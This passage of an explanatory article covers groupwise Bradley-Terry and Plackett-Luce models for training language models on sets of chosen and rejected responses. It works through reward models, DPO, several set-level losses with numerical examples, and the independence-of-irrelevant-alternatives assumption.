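# Groupwise Bradley-Terry models: learning from sets of chosen and rejected responses

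## What is the Bradley-Terry model, and how is it used to train language models?

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one item beats another. Statisticians have long used it to rank tennis players, sports teams and consumer products from records of who beat whom. AI developers use it to train language models. A person or another AI system compares two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. Developers often have four, five or sixteen responses to a prompt. A groupwise Bradley-Terry model lets them train on all of these at once by giving the probability that one set of responses beats another set.

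### Two items

Give each item $i$ a positive number $v(i)$, its strength. The Bradley-Terry model states that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{v(i)}{v(i)+v(j)}.$$

An item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 4/5. Strengths of 40 and 10 give the same probability because only the ratio matters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 and called the numbers "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

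It is often easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, the score $s(i) = \log v(i)$, which can be any real number. Put $v = e^{s}$ into the formula, divide top and bottom by $e^{s(i)}$, and the result is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(i)-s(j))}} = \sigma\big(s(i)-s(j)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. In the example, the scores are $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ and $\log 1 = 0$, and $\sigma(1.386)$ is again 0.8. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the main method for training language models on preferences depends on this property.

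The model is simple because it makes the strong assumption that the items' scores determine the probability for every pair. Among $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and in principle each could have its own probability, unrelated to the others. Bradley-Terry computes all of them from $n-1$ free numbers. It therefore always implies a single consistent order of the items, and as Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors.

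### Three items or more

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a rule for larger pools, in which a judge picks each item with probability proportional to its strength. If items A, B and C have strengths 4, 1 and 5, the total is 10, so the judge picks A with probability 0.4, B with 0.1 and C with 0.5. A is still four times as likely to be picked as B, as it was without C. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real preferences can violate it.

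Repeating the pick produces a ranking. The judge picks a first item by Luce's rule, removes it, picks again from what remains, and carries on until the pool is empty. This is the Plackett-Luce model. For a ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ from best to worst, the probability is the product of the successive picks:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{v(y_k)}{v(y_k)+v(y_{k+1})+\dots+v(y_K)}.$$

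With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula, since the last pick has only one candidate and contributes a factor of 1. What is less obvious is that the pairwise model also sits inside the larger rankings. Three rankings of A, B and C place A above B:

- A, B, C has probability 4/10 × 1/6, about 0.067.
- A, C, B has probability 4/10 × 5/6, about 0.333.
- C, A, B has probability 5/10 × 4/5, which is 0.4.

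They add up to 0.8, the same figure as for A and B alone. The numbers were not a lucky choice. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three strengths. Either the judge picks A first, or picks C first and then A over B, and the sum of the two is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+c} + \frac{c}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The strength of C drops out.

Fang and colleagues also describe another way to arrive at the same model. In this version, a judge perceives each item's score with some random error and ranks the items by their perceived scores. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly. The probabilities can then be read as describing noisy judges, such as the people who label language-model outputs.

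### Reward models

A developer has to infer Bradley-Terry scores from a record of choices, by finding scores that make those choices likely. A reward model does this with a neural network, usually a language model whose last layer is changed to output a single number. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns $r(x,y)$, which serves as the response's Bradley-Terry score. Because the network computes the score from the text, it can also score responses that no one has ever compared.

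If $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is minus the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeler actually made. When that probability was 0.8 the loss is about 0.22. When the labeler chose the response to which the model gave only 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole dataset.

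An early paper on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), asked labelers to choose the best of four continuations of a text rather than the better of two. The researchers offered four options so that labelers would get more done for each prompt they read. They had also tried asking for absolute ratings, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Their loss uses Luce's rule and equals minus the log of the chosen continuation's share of the four continuations' total strength (the printed equation lacks the minus sign). On four-way comparisons for two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

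OpenAI later collected rankings for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes labelers who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. At first OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted within a single pass because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated and each response appeared in up to $K-1$ separate updates. To fix this, OpenAI kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one item in the batch and averaged their losses. This also took less compute, since the network processed each response only once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce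 more pairs.

After training the reward model, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization removes this second stage.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a language model responds to prompt $x$ with $y$. Before preference training begins, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the reinforcement-learning stage then seeks the model that solves

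$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The penalty is necessary because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and a language model whose responses differ greatly from that text can get high rewards for bad responses.

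Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ do not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and defines

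$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

This does not yet help anyone train, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that the model could possibly write. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

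$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function thus equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to the response, plus a term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels.

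A toy case shows all of this in numbers. Suppose that a prompt has just two possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, that their rewards are 1 and 0, and that $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.859$, and the best model writes the first response with probability 0.731 and the second with 0.269. The log-ratios are 0.380 and −0.620. Neither equals the reward, and both fall short by the same amount, $\log Z \approx 0.620$. Their difference is exactly 1, as it should be. (With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is so weak that the best model writes the first response more than 99.99% of the time.)

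Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The score of a response becomes

$$s(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$. This is the reward-model loss from before, except that the score now comes from the language model itself, so fitting the comparisons trains the language model directly. At the start $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, every score is zero, and the implied probability that the preferred response wins is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments, suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The score difference is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the implied probability has risen only to 0.535. The log-ratios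 have to move a long way before the loss treats a comparison as settled.

The derivation assumes that human choices follow Bradley-Terry for some reward function. If they do not, the loss can still be used, but the derivation no longer shows that minimizing it gives the model that maximizes the reinforcement-learning objective.

The unknown constant multiplies the strength of every response to a prompt by the same factor, $Z(x)^{\beta}$. In Luce's rule, this factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels for any number of responses, not just pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show this in an appendix for full Plackett-Luce rankings of $K$ responses. The factor also cancels in the ratio used in later sections, which divides the summed strengths of several chosen responses by the total. It cancels because the loss depends only on differences between the scores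 of responses to the same prompt. A loss that compared responses to different prompts, or one response's reward to a fixed threshold, would still contain $Z(x)$.

### Many responses, one pair

In principle, then, DPO could have been groupwise from the start, and the data would have allowed it. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the standard open datasets for preference training. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to respond to each, and had GPT-4 score the resulting 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction at once, which made its scoring more consistent. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 usable pairs.

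Other datasets come from on-policy sampling, in which the model about to be trained writes the responses. The number of responses per prompt depends on the budget, because each one must be generated and scored. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of sixteen responses, sampled from several models, for most of its offline experiments. In its online experiments on mathematics, the model in training writes the responses and a rule checks the final answers, so each group splits into correct and incorrect responses, with no ranking within either set.

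Most pipelines then reduce the group to a single pair, a step known as binarisation. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses a typical on-policy recipe. It samples five responses at temperature 0.8 (a setting that controls how varied the samples are), scores them with a small ranking model, keeps the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and leaves the other three unused. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes this best-and-worst selection as the standard implementation of DPO, and Leng and colleagues call it common.

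Pairing the best response with the worst is not universal, and the main exception is UltraFeedback itself. To train the chat model Zephyr, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) paired the best of the four responses with one of the other three, chosen at random. They did this instead of always using the lowest-scored response to make the data more varied and the task harder. Their version, with about 61,000 training pairs, is still in use. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabels it with a different judge, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on it. The choice of pairs matters for any claim that training on groups beats training on pairs, because the result may depend on which pairs were used. Leng and colleagues use random pairs for their ordinary DPO baseline, and they regard best-and-worst pairs as the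 stronger baseline.

Both approaches discard a lot of data. Zephyr's version keeps fewer than a fifth of the pairs that Cui and colleagues counted, and the SimPO recipe uses only one of the ten pairs that five responses contain. These ratios overstate the loss because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, which is why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when it was trained on them as separate examples. Rafailov and colleagues kept every pair in their sentiment experiment, using all six pairs from the four completions for each of 25,000 prompts. Their Plackett-Luce loss would use the whole group in a single term, but it needs a complete ranking, which a set of mathematics answers marked only right or wrong does not have.

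## What does it mean for one set of responses to beat another?

A developer who knows only which responses to a prompt are good and which are bad needs the probability that the good set beats the bad set, but "beats" can describe several different events. Suppose the chosen set contains A, with strength 4, and B, with strength 1, while the rejected set contains C, with strength 2, and D, with strength 1. At the start of DPO-style training, though, every score is zero, so all four strengths would be 1.

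Let $V_+$ and $V_-$ be the total strengths of the chosen and rejected sets, here 5 and 3. Let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the geometric means of the strengths in each set, here 2 and about 1.414.

| What "beats" means | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-sum: one pick from the pool falls in the chosen set | $V_+/(V_+ + V_-)$ | 0.625 |
| Clean split: every chosen response outranks every rejected one | Plackett-Luce, summed over all orders of the chosen set | 0.196 |
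| One-against-all: a chosen response outranks all the rejected ones | $v(i)/(v(i)+V_-)$ for each chosen $i$ | 0.571 for A, 0.25 for B |
| All-pairs: each chosen response wins a separate contest against each rejected one | product of $v(i)/(v(i)+v(j))$ over the pairs | 0.089 |
| Mean-margin: the average chosen score beats the average rejected score | $G_+/(G_+ + G_-)$ | 0.586 |

With one response on each side, all five definitions reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. The pool then holds two responses, the chosen set has only one order, there is one contest and one pair, and the geometric mean of a single number is that number. Gupta and colleagues stress that their loss reduces to DPO in this case, but so do the other four, so this property is no reason to prefer any one of the five.

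### One pick from the pool

Set-sum is the most direct extension of Luce's rule. A judge picks one response from the pool of four, each with probability proportional to its strength. The judge picks A with probability 4/8 and B with probability 1/8, so the pick is in the chosen set with probability 5/8. Gupta and colleagues describe the pick as a single representative of the pool. Their MPO loss is minus the log of the chosen set's probability, which here gives −ln(5/8) ≈ 0.47.

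Plackett-Luce fills the first place in a ranking by this rule. The set-sum probability is therefore the probability that a chosen response comes first, regardless of how the remaining responses are ordered. The ranking A, C, D, B counts as a win for the chosen set even though B comes last. One strong response can be enough for its set to win, even if the others in the set are weak. If the strength of B fell from 1 to 0.01, the set-sum probability would fall only from 0.625 to 0.572.

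The number of responses in each set also matters. When all strengths are equal, the set-sum probability is the fraction of responses that are in the chosen set. In the online mathematics experiments of Leng and colleagues, each group has a fixed size but can contain any mix of correct and incorrect answers. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the set-sum probability is 15/16 before any training.

Statisticians had met a similar problem in team games, where the records show which team won but not how well each member played. Huang, Lin and Weng (2004), in *A Generalized Bradley-Terry Model*, extended the model from individuals to teams to estimate individual skill from team results. Huang, Weng and Lin (2006), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates*, connected such models with classification. If a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, the set-sum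 formula gives the probability that it wins.

Adding strengths is justified in classification because exactly one label is correct. Huang, Lin and Weng (2008) break a problem with many labels into several two-way problems and treat each as a contest between two disjoint sets of labels, such as "cat or dog" against "car or ship". If the correct label is among these four, the probability that it is "cat" or "dog" is the sum of those two labels' probabilities divided by the sum of all four. This is set-sum, and it follows from the definition of conditional probability. A pool of responses has no single correct member, since A and B can both be good, so applying the formula to responses assumes a judge who picks just one.

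### Every chosen response above every rejected one

The labels suggest a stricter event, which we call a clean split. If A and B are good and C and D are bad, then both A and B should outrank both C and D. This fits a simple account of how the labels were made, in which a noisy judge ranks all the responses, and the developer marks the top half as chosen and the rest as rejected, then discards the order.

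Plackett-Luce gives a probability to each of the 24 rankings of four responses, and four of them have A and B in the top two places. The order of C and D drops out of the calculation, because once A and B have gone, the probabilities of the remaining orders add up to 1. That leaves two cases:

- A first and then B has probability 4/8 × 1/4, which is 0.125.
- B first and then A has probability 1/8 × 4/7, about 0.071.

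The sum is 0.196. For a chosen set of $k$ responses, the general formula is

$$P(\text{clean split}) = \sum_{\text{orders } y_1,\dots,y_k}\;\prod_{t=1}^{k}\frac{v(y_t)}{V_- + v(y_t)+\dots+v(y_k)}.$$

The denominator at each step contains all the rejected responses and those chosen ones that the judge has not yet picked.

The gap between 0.196 and the set-sum figure of 0.625 comes from rankings such as A, C, B, D, in which a chosen response comes first but a rejected one outranks another chosen one. Under set-sum one side always wins, so the rejected set wins with probability 0.375. If a win requires a clean split, the rejected set wins only when C and D both rank above A and B, which has probability 0.077. In the 73% of cases with no clean split in either direction, neither set wins.

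This gap grows quickly with the size of the group. Leng and colleagues use eight chosen and eight rejected responses in most of their offline experiments. If all sixteen are equally strong, the set-sum probability is one half, while the probability of a clean split is 1 in 12,870, because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the sixteen.

The two events coincide when the chosen set has only one member, since ranking above every rejected response then means coming first. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) work with this case in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, where they train language models to recommend products. The prompt describes a user's past interactions, the chosen response is the title of the item the user prefers, and the rejected responses are the titles of other items. Chen and colleagues add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every ranking that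 begins with the preferred item, and the sum simplifies to that item's share of the total strength. For A alone against C and D, this is 4/7, or 0.571. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula in 2019 to train a reward model on four-way choices. Chen and colleagues put DPO scores into it and call the resulting loss S-DPO.

When there are two or more chosen responses, we have to sum over their possible orders, and the number of orders grows factorially. Two chosen responses have 2 orders, eight have 40,320, and twenty have more than $10^{18}$.

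### How to calculate a clean split

Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, found a way to avoid listing the orders. They call such data partitioned preferences, meaning that the items fall into ordered tiers but the order within each tier is unknown. For example, we may know which search results a user clicked but not which of those the user liked best. With more than two tiers, the probability is a product with one factor for each boundary between tiers.

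Their method starts from the noisy judge of the previous section, who ranks responses by their scores plus independent Gumbel errors. The calculation is easier to follow in an equivalent form based on exponential waiting times, for which Fang and colleagues cite a 1988 work by Persi Diaconis. Give each response an alarm clock that rings after a random waiting time. The waiting time follows the exponential distribution with a rate equal to the response's strength, so the clock of A, with strength 4, rings after a quarter of a time unit on average, and the clock of B after a whole unit. Two properties of exponential waiting times matter here:

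- The probability that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is Luce's rule.
- The waiting times have no memory. After one clock has rung, the others behave as if they had only just started, so the next ring follows Luce's rule among the responses that remain.

The order in which the clocks ring is therefore a Plackett-Luce ranking. (The two forms match because minus the logarithm of a response's waiting time equals its score plus a Gumbel error.)

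A clean split now means that the clocks of A and B have both rung before the first ring from C or D. The time of that first rejected ring is itself exponential, with rate 2 + 1 = 3. Suppose that it comes at time $t$. By then the clock of A has rung with probability $1-e^{-4t}$ and the clock of B with probability $1-e^{-t}$. For a fixed $t$ these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Averaging the product over all possible values of $t$ gives

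$$P(\text{clean split}) = \int_0^\infty 3e^{-3t}\,\big(1-e^{-4t}\big)\big(1-e^{-t}\big)\,dt.$$

Replacing $e^{-3t}$ by a new variable $u$ turns this into an integral from 0 to 1. The general form, which Ma and colleagues derive from the Gumbel errors, is

$$P(\text{clean split}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i\ \text{chosen}}\Big(1-u^{\,v(i)/V_-}\Big)\,du.$$

In the example, multiplying out the brackets and integrating each term gives $1-\tfrac{3}{7}-\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{3}{8}$, which is 0.196 again.

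A computer can approximate the probability without multiplying out the brackets. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, evaluates the product in the middle of each slice and takes the average. Ten slices already give 0.194. Each slice needs one factor per chosen response, so the work for the probability grows with the number of slices times the number of chosen responses. More responses also need more slices, and training needs the gradient as well. Ma and colleagues show that, with both included, the computation needed for a fixed level of error grows roughly with the cube of the tier's size, far slower than the factorial growth of the sum over orders.

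*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) applies the clean split to DPO. It puts DPO scores into the sum over orders and concludes that training on this sum directly is infeasible even for a moderate number of chosen responses. An appendix derives the waiting-time integral but then expands the product inside it, which produces $2^k$ terms for $k$ chosen responses. Direct training is still feasible for groups of the size that language-model developers use. Eight chosen responses give 256 terms, which take trivial computation compared with running a language model on sixteen texts. Many of the terms nearly cancel, so rounding errors could become a problem, but computing the integral numerically avoids this.

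Instead of the exact probability, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation. A clean split is the result of drawing $k$ responses from the pool without putting any back and ending up with exactly the chosen set. Their version puts each response back after the draw. If $K$ is the size of the whole pool, the probability that $k$ draws produce every chosen response exactly once is

$$k!\prod_{i\ \text{chosen}}\frac{v(i)}{V_+ + V_-},$$

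which is 2 × 4/8 × 1/8 = 0.125 in the example. This can never exceed the true probability. Without replacement, each draw removes a competitor and so raises the chances of the chosen responses still in the pool.

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the error: the true probability is at most $(1+V_+/V_-)^{k-1}$ times the approximation. In the example, the limit is 2.67 and the actual ratio is 1.57. The limit is tighter when the rejected responses are strong, so they suggest choosing harder rejected responses. But the limit loosens as training succeeds, because the chosen set becomes stronger relative to the rejected set. If the strengths of C and D shrink to almost nothing, a clean split is nearly certain, but the approximation only rises to 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.32, because two draws with replacement will often produce A twice. With two chosen responses, the approximation can never exceed 0.5,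 and it approaches 0.5 only when the two are equally strong. It therefore favours equal strengths inside the chosen set, although the labels contain no information about that.

The formula is older than DPO. Ma and colleagues used the same lower bound as a baseline and credited it to a 2010 paper by Hino and colleagues. In their simulations with known true strengths, the integral recovered those strengths better than the bound did.

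Zhu and colleagues tested their loss on recommendation using NDCG@5, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first five recommendations. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and recommendation requests from Reddit, their loss scored 0.137, compared with 0.115 for the sum of the DPO losses of all chosen-rejected pairs and 0.104 for S-DPO. On the book dataset Goodreads, their loss scored 0.129 and the pairwise sum 0.125, a difference about the size of the reported standard errors. These results support using all the positive items at once, at least where users name several good ones, but they do not test the approximation against the exact probability. Zhu and colleagues computed the exact loss only for training examples with at most three chosen items, which left too little data for an informative test of the recommendations. Leng and colleagues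 do not test the approximation either, because their controlled comparison covers the other four losses in the table above and leaves out the clean split.

### Separate contests

Another method, one-against-all, treats each chosen response as if it were the only one. It compares A with C and D, which gives 4/7, or 0.571, and then compares B with C and D, which gives 1/4. Each figure is the exact Plackett-Luce probability that the chosen response outranks every rejected one. Leng and colleagues extend S-DPO this way, averaging its loss over the chosen responses. In the example, the two losses are 0.56 and 1.39, which average 0.97.

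Multiplying 0.571 by 0.25 gives 0.143, which is less than the true probability of 0.196 that both A and B outrank C and D. The product is too low because it treats the two contests as independent, but A and B face the same opponents in a single ranking. If the clocks of C and D both ring late, A and B are both more likely to win.

All-pairs also splits up the rejected set. A beats C with probability 4/6 and D with probability 4/5. B beats C with probability 1/3 and D with probability 1/2. The product of the four is 0.089, less than half the true probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses a simpler case of the same error to explain why comparisons that share a response need to be treated jointly.

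In that paper's example, three responses have equal strength, so each outranks both of the others with probability 1/3. If the two pairwise comparisons were independent coin flips, the probability would be 1/4.

Multiplying pair probabilities always underestimates the true probability. For a chosen response of strength $a$ and rejected responses of strengths $c$ and $d$, the true probability is $a/(a+c+d)$, and the product of the two pair probabilities is $a^2/\big((a+c)(a+d)\big)$. When both are written with numerator $a^2$, their denominators are $a^2+ac+ad$ and $a^2+ac+ad+cd$, so the extra $cd$ makes the product smaller. Splitting a ranking into more contests can therefore only lower the computed probability, which in the example falls from 0.196 to 0.143 to 0.089. With eight chosen and eight rejected responses, all equally strong, the probability that every chosen response ranks above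 every rejected one is about $8\times10^{-5}$, but the all-pairs product is $(1/2)^{64}$, or about $5\times10^{-20}$.

These products would be correct for data gathered in separate contests, for instance by asking a new judge about each pair, but they are wrong for a single ranking split in two. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection when they call the pairwise sum's independence "spurious". In practice, the all-pairs loss reduces the problem by averaging the losses over pairs, whereas the product would add them up. The four losses in the example average 0.61. As with reward models, averaging keeps large groups from dominating, but it does not restore the dependence between pairs that share a response.

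### Comparing averages

Mean-margin compares the average scores of the two sets. A and B score 1.386 and 0, which average 0.693. C and D score 0.693 and 0, which average 0.347. The logistic function maps the difference, 0.347, to 0.586. Because a score is the logarithm of a strength, averaging scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the strengths. The geometric means are 2 and 1.414, and 2/(2 + 1.414) is also 0.586.

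When the two sets are the same size, set-sum has a matching description in terms of arithmetic means. The chosen strengths average 2.5 and the rejected ones 1.5, and 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5) is 0.625. The choice of mean has large consequences. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a single number near zero can pull a geometric mean down a long way. If the strength of B falls to 0.01, set-sum barely moves, as before, but mean-margin drops from 0.586 to 0.124 and the probability of a clean split drops from 0.196 to 0.003. On this point mean-margin behaves more like the clean split: a chosen set with one very weak member does badly. (How far each loss then raises the weak member is a question about gradients, which a later section takes up.)

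Mean-margin does not, however, give the probability of any event in a Plackett-Luce ranking. In the example, all four strengths are whole numbers, so every ranking and every set of rankings has a rational probability. But the mean-margin figure is exactly $2-\sqrt{2}$, which is irrational. Zhu and colleagues criticize DMPO, a recommendation loss that compares one chosen item with the average score of the rejected ones, on similar grounds. They call it ad hoc because it has no coherent interpretation as the likelihood of a ranking.

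In some models of team games, a team's score is the sum of its members' scores, which means multiplying their strengths, whereas set-sum adds them. A and B then have a joint strength of 4 × 1 = 4, C and D have 2 × 1 = 2, and the first team wins with probability 0.667. Adding and multiplying give the same model for teams of one but different models for larger teams. Mean-margin is the multiplying model with an adjustment for team size.

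### Judgements about a set as a whole

So far, the labels have belonged to individual responses, and the developer has derived preferences between sets from them. But some preferences exist only between sets. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of a user asking a model for a random digit. 3 is no better an answer than 5, but a set of answers spread over all ten digits is better than one made up mostly of 7s. Likewise, a picture of a female software engineer is no better or worse than one of a male software engineer, but a set of pictures that shows only men is biased.

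Wang and colleagues start from a reward $r(G)$ for a whole group $G$ of responses, and they apply Bradley-Terry to two groups:

$$P(G_w \text{ beats } G_l) = \sigma\big(r(G_w)-r(G_l)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues then repeat the DPO derivation with groups in place of single responses. The reward of a group becomes $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the group's probabilities under the trained and reference models, plus a constant that cancels. The model samples its responses independently, so a group's probability is the product of its members' probabilities, and its reward is the sum of their scores. This is the multiplying model from team games. To stop larger groups from having more extreme rewards, Wang and colleagues replace the product with a geometric mean, which turns the sum of the scores into their average and gives the mean-margin loss. For two groups of the same size $k$, this is equivalent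 to dividing $\beta$ by $k$.

The derivation begins with a preference about the whole set, but the final formula contains only the scores of individual responses. If every digit has the same score, the sets 1, 4, 8 and 7, 7, 7 have the same average, so the model gives each an even chance of winning. The two sets also score equally under the other four formulas. No fixed individual scores can express a preference for variety. Information about variety comes from the data, where the developer fills the chosen sets with evenly spread digits and the rejected sets with too many 7s. Lowering the score of 7 then reduces the loss, and the trained model writes 7 less often than the reference model did.

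This corrects the bias of the reference model but could overcorrect, because lowering the score of 7 would keep reducing the loss even after 7 had become as rare as the other digits. Wang and colleagues add an NLL term on the chosen responses, which should limit this because it is smallest when the model's frequencies match those in the chosen sets. The reason they give for adding it is different. Without it, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range in the prompt.

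With that addition, training on groups did make outputs more varied. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups of random numbers and tested it on 100 prompts. Its distribution was more even than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO 80% of the time. They also trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of six pictures per occupation, which covered two genders and three races. They measured variety with the Simpson index, which is 0 when every picture falls in the same category. For gender, the index rose from 0.110 to 0.283 with ordinary DPO and to 0.353 with groups. For race, it rose from 0.124 to 0.447 with ordinary DPO and to 0.516 with groups. Supervised fine-tuning reached 0.318 for gender and 0.454 for race, slightly ahead of ordinary DPO, so much of the improvement did not require comparing sets.

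Wang and colleagues also applied the loss to ordinary response quality, where a preference between individual responses does make sense. They marked responses from Llama 3 70B as chosen and those from the 8B model as rejected, so some labels are wrong because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. But if the larger model is better on average, it is more likely to win when the average quality of several responses from each model is compared than when single responses are. With these labels, training on groups of two or three worked better than training on single responses. When GPT-4o compared the groups and supplied more accurate labels, only groups of two kept an advantage, and it was slight. In this experiment the gain came from averaging out labelling errors, which requires no preference about the set as a whole.

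## What must be true of preferences for the set model to hold?

The set-sum model assumes that a judge picks one response from a pool, with probability proportional to each response's fixed strength. If real judges choose differently, the best-fitting scores can be badly wrong and may even rank a less popular response above a more popular one.

### The odds between two responses must not depend on the rest of the pool

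The classic counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives is the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention in their survey. Half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. This gives drivers no new reason to take the bus, so half the commuters should still drive and the rest should divide between the two buses. But Luce's rule must keep the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, and since the two buses are equally attractive, it gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3.

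The mistake arises because the noisy-judge version of the model, which economists call a random utility model, requires the judge's Gumbel errors for different items to be independent. The errors for the two buses are not independent, because a commuter who feels like taking the bus this morning feels that way about either colour. Treating them as independent gives the bus two chances at a high error. The higher of two independent Gumbel errors has the same distribution as one, shifted up by ln 2 (about 0.69), so two copies of an item count as one item of twice the strength.

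Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text violate the assumption because any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Suppose a pool holds one chosen and one rejected response of equal strength, so the set-sum probability is 0.5. Adding a copy of the chosen response raises that probability to 2/3 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.41, although nothing has improved. The clean-split probability instead falls from 0.5 to 1/3, because both chosen responses now have to outrank the rejected one.

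Xu and colleagues showed how this affects a trained reward model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions that favoured a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. These annotators picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether they saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs, but the one trained on groups of four agreed on fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing.

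In a group of four, the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the picks, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Luce's rule assigns strengths in proportion to these shares, so the less popular kind of answer comes out stronger.

The annotators in that experiment picked a single answer, but set labels can cause the same error. Suppose 70% of annotators mark all three GPT-4 answers as chosen and the GPT-3.5 answer as rejected, while 30% do the reverse. If the three GPT-4 answers are near-copies, a good fit should make each of them 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as strong as the GPT-3.5 answer. The last column below gives the ratio that minimizes each loss from the previous section.

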